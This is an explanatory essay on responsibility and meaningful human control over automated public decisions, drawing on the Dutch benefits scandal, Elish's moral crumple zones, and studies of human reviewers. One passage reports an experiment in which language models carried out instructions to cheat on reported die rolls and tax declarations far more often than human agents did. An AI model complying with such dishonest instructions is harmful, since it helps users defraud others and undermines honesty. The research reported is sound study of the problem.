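The government has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. Many had low incomes or a migration background, and some lost their homes or jobs. The model can't have caused all of this harm. Some of the best-known victims came under suspicion because a team of fraud investigators targeted everyone who used a particular childminding agency. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 such families. It is much less clear how many of the other victims the model selected.

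In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it was mostly institutions that were held responsible, not individuals. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election that March and led the next government. The public prosecutor declined to open a criminal investigation. The data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros, which moved money from one part of the state to another. The government promised each affected parent at least 30,000 euros, though many waited years for a full settlement.

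So parents were owed repair and an explanation, and they eventually got some of each, but almost no individual faced serious personal consequences. People chose to include nationality and applied the all-or-nothing rule, so the cause was different from that of Matthias's gap, though the result looks similar. In 2017 a senior legal adviser in the tax administration wrote that the office had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. In Robodebt, too, the people with the power to stop did not act on what was known. The scandal is strong evidence that a large organisation can spread responsibility until nobody feels it, but it gives little support to the claim that learning machines cause harm nobody can foresee.

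### Blame for the nearest person

Sometimes one person instead gets blame that others deserve more. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. But no gauge in the control room directly showed the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also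 known for weeks about a recurring clog in the pipes and chosen not to shut the reactor down.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was wheeling her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors later decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also found that Uber supervised its drivers poorly, and the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. People who watch a machine that rarely fails are well known to stop paying attention, so Uber had reason to expect a lapse like hers.

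Elish's evidence is a close reading of a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that this pattern occurs but not how often. The housing officer risks the same blame, because officially she decided all 1,000 cases, including those whose files she never opened. A fair inquiry would ask how many files she had time to read, what the screen showed her, and who set those conditions.

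In surveys, however, Hidalgo and colleagues found that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command, a pattern that appeared in their stories about creative work. The two findings are compatible. The manager is the nearest person left to blame if a machine replaces a junior employee, but the employee is if she stays to watch it. An organisation can therefore influence who gets the blame by choosing who watches the machine, which is a reason to be suspicious when a human reviewer has no real power.

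### Whether delegation makes people cheat

Responsibility also affects how people behave beforehand. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

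In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for which number to report for each roll, some chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from, and the rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, let those in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

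| How the participant reported | Honest participants, both studies |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

The dial's format may have lowered its honesty figure. The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. Someone who moved it one notch towards profit may not have felt they were cheating. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls, so the format probably explains only part of the difference. The simplest explanation for the rest is that people find it easier to ask for profit than to write "if the die shows 1, report 6".

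In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. The writers described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a fourth study, where earnings were taxed and the proceeds went to the Red Cross, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income than they told human agents to declare (82.9 per cent against 85.0 per cent). So the way people give instructions seems to matter much more than whether a machine receives them.

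The bigger difference was that language models obeyed instructions to cheat fully more often than people did. According to Köbis and colleagues, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of these instructions, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all now old, so the rates may well differ for current ones. The stakes were also only a few cents, and nobody risked a job or a prosecution. Adding a warning to the instructions reduced the cheating. A flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, placed directly after the user's own words, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. That is awkward for a large organisation, which would have to write a separate prohibition for every kind of task.

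These experiments are a reason to be cautious about claims of responsibility gaps. If a benefits manager tells an agent to "recover as much as possible" and it invents debts, she may sincerely say she never asked for that. But she chose an instruction that left the method open and gave it to a system less likely than a clerk to refuse. If she knew or should have known this, she is to blame for at least some of the false debts.

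## What makes human control meaningful

The benefits manager who tells an agent to "recover as much as possible" can give the order and later withdraw it, but she has no say in between, even if the agent makes up debts. People who call for "meaningful human control" want more than the power to start and stop a system, because almost every automated system would meet that standard. They first had to work out how much more in a debate about weapons.

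### From weapons to civilian decisions

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Article 36, a British campaign group, began publishing papers in 2013 arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over every individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting the idea at the centre of the debate, where it attracted far more interest from governments than calls for a ban. People can understand the idea without technical training. It also let diplomats avoid a dispute over the definition of "autonomous". Britain's defence ministry reserved the word for systems that understand higher-level intent, which no weapon did, while the American definition covers missile defences already in use and arguably even landmines. The phrase's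 "constructive ambiguity" also allowed governments that wanted different things to support it.

In September 2026 a UN expert group affirmed that obeying international law requires human control and judgment. But the final text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). On 21 November, governments meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The governments did not commit to binding rules, and activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

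Diplomats kept the phrase "meaningful human control" vague, but two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from weapons but argued that human control matters wherever a machine can put someone's life, physical integrity, freedom or privacy at risk. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that other researchers have since applied their account to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and smart homes.

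### Guidance control

Putting a person next to the machine does not guarantee control. She may press a button whenever a light comes on, without the information to judge whether she should. She may be able to change parts of the process but not the most important one, or she may misjudge what the machine can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore looked for a better idea of control in the philosophy of free will. They took it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people are morally responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. This has two parts:

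1. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. In a fairly wide range of circumstances, it must recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it.
2. The process must be the person's own. She must see that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them, and she must believe this on good evidence.

A woman with a severe fear of open spaces may see that someone in the street needs help and know that she ought to go out, but be unable to. She lacks guidance control because her fear stops her from acting on a reason she recognises. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well but still lacks guidance control, because those reasons are someone else's.

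Fischer and Ravizza's theory is a form of compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. In this theory, responsibility depends on how the decision process works and whether someone has taken responsibility for it. A person who settles an important question by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen that method, so she can't blame the coin for the result. Similarly, people can still be responsible when a machine makes part of a decision. If responsibility required a human power to act free of all causes, handing any part of a decision to a machine might end it.

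### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two parts of guidance control into two conditions. The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its staff and software, to respond demonstrably and verifiably to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.

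The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain the difference between knowing something and being right by luck. Suppose a tennis fan switches on the television, sees Federer win match point against Nadal, and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer goes on to win this year too, so the fan is right, but the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick held that a belief tracks a fact only if the person would hold the belief if the fact were true and would not hold it if the fact were false.

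A machine can be right by luck in the same way. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a program learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and gets every new picture right. But it has learned to look for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing in it, so it will label a husky in the snow a wolf. A record of correct answers therefore does not establish tracking, which depends on what the system would do if the facts were different.

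The formula that scored Rosa's housing application failed this test. Her family had nowhere proper to sleep, but it gave her the same score as if her sister had had two spare bedrooms. Tracking also requires the result to change for the right reason. If the office had recorded the kitchen floor correctly but given no points for it, the system would have registered the fact without responding to it as a reason. The system need not be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will have to set a reasonable threshold, and that it can be higher in a hospital than in a shop.

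Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system must meet two requirements. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Even if everyone means well, nobody both knows what could go wrong and sees preventing it as their job. Tracing is therefore useful before any harm happens, as well as for assigning blame afterwards.

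### Why control needs neither constant operation nor a button

Responsibility for an outcome can go back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but she could have chosen not to drink before driving. A pilot may have no time to override a collision-avoidance system in an emergency, but she had a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit would let her do her job. If the manufacturer made such checks impossible, responsibility may go back further, to the designers.

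Someone can control a system without operating it. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide where and when to use a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require someone to be close to the action. But they doubt that current procedures are enough, because a commander would need to know, among other things, how the weapon behaves around civilians, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators have been trained.

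A stop button doesn't satisfy either condition, though it may be worth having for other reasons. It doesn't make the system respond to anything, and a person who doesn't understand the system won't know when to press it.

People can sometimes gain control of a machine by changing its surroundings. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. Similarly, a housing office could let software handle only straightforward swaps between tenants and send everyone living with relatives to a caseworker.

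A system can be under human control in this sense and still be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack that gives her an advantage. They say that both conditions hold, because the weapon responds to her reasons and she knows she is answerable. Similarly, a council that deliberately wrote a cruel housing policy could be in full control of the software that applied it.

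### Four versions of the housing office

Four hypothetical offices each have 1,000 applicants. In the first, a clerk signs every letting the score recommends. The supplier's engineers know the score misses families like Rosa's but expect the clerk to catch them, while the clerk thinks the score already covers everyone who is homeless. In the second, a clerk reads every file, knows what the score leaves out, and overrides it in one case in five. The third office lets a points formula decide automatically. Councillors wrote the formula, auditors test it, and the head of housing understands it and answers for it. The fourth uses an automatic model with a good record, but nobody at the council or the supplier knows where it goes wrong.

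| Version | Does a person act in every case? | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who approves everything | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Clerk who understands and often departs from the score | Yes | Passes if she departs for relevant reasons | Passes |
| Automatic system with audited rules | No | Passes if the audit covers the relevant reasons | Passes |
| Automatic system nobody understands | No | Unproven | Fails |

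A clerk who approves everything adds nothing to tracking, because she would sign even if there were a strong reason not to. Tracing fails because no one person has both the engineers' knowledge and the clerk's responsibility.

The clerk who departs from the score does better, but how often she departs from it proves little. If she moves people up the list because they were polite to her, she is relying on an irrelevant detail, as the wolf program did with the snow. Giving her pairs of files that differ in a single fact can show what affects her decisions. Her decision should depend on facts such as where the family sleeps, not on whether the applicant said thank you.

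Auditors can test the automatic formula in the same way, by changing one fact at a time in a sample of old files. Rosa's formula would have failed this test until the council added a field for sleeping arrangements. An audit that checked only the arithmetic would not have shown why.

The fully automatic office can therefore be under meaningful human control while an office where a clerk is involved in every case is not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their two conditions necessary, so a system that fails either condition is not under meaningful human control, but a system that meets both might still lack something they did not consider.

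The office with the mysterious model is the hardest to judge. Its good record may come from responding to the right reasons or to something irrelevant, like snow. Outside tests could settle which, but tracing would still fail if nobody knew the system's limits. Kozlovski points out that the account leaves open how deep this knowledge must go, and whether knowing how a system typically behaves is enough. If it is, the council could satisfy the account by testing the model thoroughly and appointing someone who knows the results and accepts responsibility, even if she can't understand how the model works internally. That seems right, since a doctor can responsibly prescribe a well-tested drug that nobody can fully explain.

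### In the loop, on the loop, and oversight

Engineers and lawyers often describe human involvement as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use both terms loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the system cannot issue a decision until she acts, and on the loop if it issues decisions without her but she can stop or change them.

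A housing officer is in the loop if no offer letter goes out until she signs it, and on the loop if each letter goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it. A well-known scale of automation puts these arrangements one step apart, but if she is off sick, nobody gets an offer under the first arrangement and everybody on the list gets one under the second.

Baum and Laux add that people on the loop can correct the system at three points. They can watch it and intervene before a decision takes effect, review past decisions and change how it handles later ones, or set limits in advance and revise them as they learn how it behaves. Only an intervention before the decision takes effect can help Rosa this month. A week-long review still counts as such an intervention if the letters are held until it ends.

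Oversight, as Baum and Laux use the term, is a role on the loop, and it is more demanding than a role in the loop. An overseer must be prepared for the job and able to monitor the system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. The clerk who approves everything is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system. One person can have both roles, but then she is checking a process she is part of. Where an office can't avoid this, Baum and Laux suggest adding someone independent at another level who looks for patterns across many cases.

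"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position, and "oversight" describes a job, whereas meaningful human control is a property of the whole arrangement, including councillors and designers who may never open a case file. Baum and Laux deliberately avoid committing to a theory of responsibility, and see work on meaningful human control as a natural complement to their own.

### Four properties to design for

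Tracking and tracing tell designers what to achieve, but give them little idea of where to start. Researchers have translated the two conditions into four properties that an office can work on:

1. The system has explicit moral limits and stays within them. These cover where people ought to use it, as well as where it can work. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use of it.
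2. People and software have compatible pictures of the task. If officers think "homeless" means having nowhere proper to sleep, and the formula counts only people with a certain box ticked, they will misunderstand its results.
3. Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. An officer with 15 working hours to approve 1,000 lettings has 54 seconds for each. She has the authority to refuse any of them, but hardly the ability to tell which.
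4. Every action of the system is linked to decisions by people who know they are responsible. The link should work in both directions. A councillor who sets the penalty for arrears should know what it will do to families, and someone who looks into Rosa's refusal should be able to find out who set it.

An office that completely lacks any one of these four does not have meaningful human control, though having them all does not guarantee it. Each is a matter of degree, so an office can improve one at a time. The moral limits are probably the hardest to build in, because people disagree about where they lie and because someone must be able to decide that a case falls outside them.

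### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, but people can have bad reasons or be mistaken about the facts. Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires someone acts on, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking can't mean following people's intentions and plans, as several researchers had interpreted it, because even a hypnotised person acts on beliefs and desires. Such a person lacks the ability to respond to good reasons, and that ability was the point of Fischer and Ravizza's theory.

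A housing manager may want quiet tenants who never complain. Software that learned to pick them would track her motives closely, but not the reasons for having social housing.

Veluwenkamp's correction causes a problem of its own, however:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system does harm.
2. Its defenders say that tracking helps to do this, because the people whose reasons the system follows are the ones in control.
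3. If a moral reason for one person is equally a reason for everybody, tracking it can't single anyone out.
4. So the account conflicts with moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, in which all moral reasons are like this.

The fact that Rosa's children need beds is a reason for the officer, the councillor and the programmer alike, so we can't tell which of them is responsible by finding that the software responds to it. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine responsibility, and to let tracking determine only whether the system responds to the right things. The account loses very little with this change, since tracing already requires someone who knows that she is answerable.

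When a commander knowingly launches an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count her weapon as under control because it serves her reasons. If only good reasons count, the weapon fails the tracking condition, and she would have to answer for a weapon that is not under meaningful human control. That sounds odd, but it may not matter much in practice, because the tracing condition leads to her either way.

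Kozlovski raises a different difficulty for Veluwenkamp. Suppose a gambling addict asks a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. A car that followed only good reasons might refuse, and many people would think the car should not interfere with his choice. One answer is that people's right to choose where they go is itself a good reason for the car to obey. But someone has to decide how far that right extends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about which reasons are relevant.

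### When reasons don't settle the answer

Even if everybody agreed on the relevant reasons, they might not determine which option is best. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination, and uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be strange to say that they were exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, and it usually doesn't.

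The housing office has choices like this. Suppose Rosa's family has 52 points, now that the office has recorded them as homeless, and a man leaving hospital has 53, so he gets the last flat. If each child were worth 11 points instead of 10, Rosa's family would have 54 and would get it. Moral reasons don't settle whether the right number is 10 or 11, so the formula ranks the man above Rosa's family even though his claim may be no stronger than theirs.

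Kozlovski argues that three existing proposals don't solve the problem. Following only good reasons doesn't help, because the good reasons themselves fail to settle the choice. Setting moral limits on where the system operates rules out some cases, but hard choices remain within those limits. The third proposal, by Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. A driver's wish to steer by hand is close to the action, while her aim of getting home safely is further away. If she fails to brake for an obstacle, the car takes over, because her wish to steer now conflicts with her aim of getting home safely. This works when one reason clearly outranks another, but giving every reason a value assumes a common scale that may not exist.

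Tracing becomes harder too. In another of Kozlovski's examples, a meal-planning system recommends a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess". That is a reason to choose the banana, but the pear is sweet, and the explanation leaves out why creaminess should matter more than sweetness. A doctor who relies on a similar system to give an organ to one patient instead of another can't properly answer for the choice unless she knows what trade-off the designers built in.

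Kozlovski mentions several possible solutions but leaves developing them to later research. People could pick one of several reasonable ways of making a vague standard precise. They could commit to one option, which the philosopher Ruth Chang says can give them a new reason to choose it. Or the system could decline to make a recommendation, though a system that often did so would be of little use.

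A defender of tracking can adapt the idea of commitment to the housing office. Councillors could debate how much a child should count, choose 10 points, and publish their decision. The formula would then respond to a reason that people had deliberately created, and anyone who objected would know whom to ask. This works well when the same trade-off recurs, but much less well for a commander deciding how to punish soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages, because the next mutiny may be very different.

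### Does the phrase secure anything?

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems that the philosopher Linda Eggert has raised with the popular notion of meaningful human control: compliance, dignity and responsibility. Weapons illustrate all three. A person in control of a weapon can still break the law. If dying by a machine's choice is degrading, it may be no less degrading because an officer approved the machine a year earlier. A person may also be present without deserving the blame.

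Amoroso and Tamburrini had already proposed three human roles that address the same concerns. The "fail-safe actor" stops a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack. The "accountability attractor" is someone a court could fairly hold responsible. The "moral agency enactor" ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. They think the amount of control should depend on the weapon. The Israeli Harpy can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to destroy, and civilians may enter the area in that time. A system that shoots down incoming rockets raises fewer problems. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore require a high level of human control by default and allow exceptions only when states agree on them for particular weapons and uses.

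Tracking and tracing address Eggert's three problems unevenly. They help most with responsibility, because tracing requires someone who understands the system and knows she is answerable. They help with compliance only if the reasons the system tracks include the law. They help least with dignity, since the automatic housing office with audited rules meets both conditions although no person ever considers Rosa individually. That will not satisfy someone who thinks she is owed individual consideration. Defenders can reply that control was never meant to meet every objection to automation, but they should not then present it as if it does.

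Wilson and colleagues criticize the language of human involvement more broadly. They call it "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies make their products sound greener than they are. They object mainly to the phrase "human in the loop", which fits a remote-controlled robot, where sensor readings go to a person and instructions go back to the motors. A loan or housing decision usually has no such return path, so calling it a loop reassures people without explaining what the human does. They advise readers to ask what effect the person has and whether there is any evidence of it.

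"Meaningful human control" is open to the same charge, since its vagueness helped make it popular with governments. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the phrase was useful for starting negotiations and now needs to be given content. The Delft account supplies some, because a system can fail its conditions, as the office with the obliging clerk did. But whoever applies the conditions also chooses which reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is enough, and a council that wanted to reassure people with little effort could choose very easy standards for both. Residents can make that harder by asking the council to publish which facts it changed in its tests, how often the ranking responded correctly, and who answers for the result by name.

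## How well human reviewers correct machines

A council may publish its tests of its housing software and name the person responsible for it, but it will usually still rely on an officer to catch individual mistakes. Whether she improves the decisions depends on how many of the software's errors she corrects and how many of its correct outputs she wrongly changes.

Suppose the software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The officer corrects 30 of those errors but also reverses 45 decisions that were right. That leaves 100 − 30 + 45 = 115 errors, 15 more than if nobody had checked. Her manager may not notice, because she can point to 30 corrected errors, and a family that lost its flat when she wrongly reversed a decision looks much like one that the software refused.

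In general, let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if c × e is greater than s × (1 − e). This officer corrects 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly changes 5 per cent of the correct decisions. With a machine error rate of 10 per cent, she removes errors from 3 per cent of all decisions and introduces them into 4.5 per cent. She would break even if s fell to about 3.3 per cent and c stayed the same.

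The same officer's review would help less with more accurate software, and could even increase the number of errors. If the software made 300 errors, she would correct 90 and add 35 new ones, leaving 245. If it made only 20, she would correct 6 and add 49, leaving 63, about three times as many as the software made alone. An office that upgrades its software therefore can't assume that human review still reduces errors.

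When a decision has only two possible answers, every override either fixes an error or creates one, so overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. The officer was right in 30 of her 75 overrides, or 40 per cent. But this count treats all errors as equally bad. Her overrides still reduce harm overall if each correction prevents more than one and a half times the harm that each wrong override causes.

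The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also counts human oversight as effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they knew, so in February 2023 they recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each person also received a loan of 100 units, worth 4.30 euros, which grew to 300 units, and chose how much to repay. The sums stood for job performance and the repayment for reliability in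 repaying a loan. On average, people got 61 sums right and paid back 108 units.

The researchers then trained a "generic" and a "fair" model for hiring, and another pair for lending. All four were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and each predicted whether an applicant would be among the top 30 per cent. The fair models used age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The generic models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out gender and nationality lowered accuracy from about 91 per cent to 84.5 per cent.

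In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. No AI was available to 460 of them, while 474 used the fair AI and 477 used the generic AI. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each trait, and the researchers told people plainly whether relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done, which gave them a reason to take good advice.

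Most people made little use of the AI's ratings. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair and the generic AI equally often. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer account, compares the applicants they chose with the ones the AI recommended.

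| Group | Lending: units repaid by those chosen | Lending: by those the AI recommended | Hiring: sums by those chosen | Hiring: by those the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The professionals chose applicants about as well as random selection would have, whether or not they had an AI. They would have done better by following the AI, though probably by less than the table suggests, because the researchers trained and tested the models on these same applicants.

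Without an AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men, most clearly among male professionals. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italians. This change was larger among the Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. The fair AI ignored nationality, but German professionals who used it still preferred Germans.

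So the generic AI changed who got the job or the loan, despite the warning and even though people followed it only slightly more often than chance. People did not rate the fair AI as fairer than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues also found no relation between whether people said they had relied on the AI and whether they had followed it, so an employer will learn very little by asking staff how carefully they check a system.

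Thirteen of the professionals later gave interviews. They thought they were better than an AI at judging individual circumstances, and some wanted facts the screen did not show, such as a résumé or whether the applicant was married. They also tended to put their employer's interests first. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their choices turned out. The interviewees were few and had volunteered, but their answers suggest that a reviewer may notice discrimination and let it through because she assumes it is company policy.

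The task was artificial, since a real recruiter could call a candidate's references and would not be predicting how fast someone can add numbers. The experiment is good evidence that warning professionals about a biased system is not enough to make them correct it, but weaker evidence of how often recruiters override software at work.

### Why reviewers miss errors and add new ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer may do nothing because no alarm went off, or follow advice that contradicts the evidence in front of her. Green (2021) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Green adds that automation bias persists even after training and explicit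 instructions to verify the output.

Judges seem much less prone to automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in the research on criminal courts, and one study they review found that the influence of risk scores fell over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Automation bias therefore probably depends a good deal on the job and the person doing it.

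Reviewers who feel free to ignore a machine may do so selectively. According to Green, judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, people's stated preferences for men or women, and for Germans or Italians, influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one. This is partly reassuring, because the researchers had worried that prejudiced people would use a fair score as a baseline and discriminate more precisely. But fair advice did not reduce the influence of people's prejudices either.

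Time pressure makes it harder for reviewers to correct machines. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies the Los Angeles Superior Court, where companies that buy old debts ask to win cases because the defendant never responded. Staff lawyers have about four minutes to check each file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements. In 188 cases where the court had granted the request, 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. These were ordinary human reviews, but adding a machine's output to the same workload would not by itself give reviewers time to check it.

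Rare errors are hard to catch even without a deadline. Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, and that reviewers who rely on AI may gradually lose the expertise they need. If the software gets one case in 200 wrong and an officer reviews 40 a day, she will see about one error a week. Approval is the right answer in the other 199 cases, so she gets almost no practice at finding mistakes. If her manager also rewards speed, she is at a disadvantage when she reads carefully.

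However carefully a reviewer reads a file, she can't learn facts it leaves out. An officer who sees only Rosa's score and the words "staying with sister" has no more information than the formula had. The bail judges who outperformed their algorithm seem to have done so by using information it lacked, which is a good reason to let a reviewer phone the family. A reviewer also can't correct a decision that never reaches her, such as the refusals of the 880 applicants whose files nobody opened. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs go to reviewers, however competent they are.

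### Green's case against oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that such policies can do harm:

1. Governments answer worries about an algorithm's errors, bias or rigidity by promising that a person will oversee its decisions.
2. Most evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably and often override algorithms for the worse.
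3. So the promise makes a flawed algorithm look safe to use without correcting its flaws.
4. It also shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to front-line staff who have little power over it.

One of Green's examples is the *Loomis* case, in which the court let judges consider COMPAS scores as long as they kept their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that may only accompany sentences judges would have passed anyway. If the score is meant to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and then the court's worries about errors and bias apply.

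Some official guidance treats frequent overrides as a sign that human review is genuine. Green replies that if a government expects its staff to overrule an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

The second premise is too strong as a general claim. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their screening tool's errors, and some bail judges clearly improve decisions. The evidence also covers only some ways of organising review, so it can't show that every arrangement would fail.

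*Better together* argues instead that involving people in AI decisions is a normative and political choice, which a society might make even if machines could do all the overseeing. This may be a good reason to keep a person in charge. But governments usually promise that the person will protect the public from the machine's mistakes, and a political preference for human involvement does not ensure that protection.

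Green wants algorithms to be supervised. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and could start only after public review and approval. The objection to the second premise doesn't defeat this proposal, because an agency whose reviewers do well could show it. But a small council can't run a trial for every tool it buys. It could use results from a similar office, but the same reviewers may help with one machine and do harm with another. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore argues for continuous assessment of human control, without which oversight might even make things worse for the people affected.

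### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when people were the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

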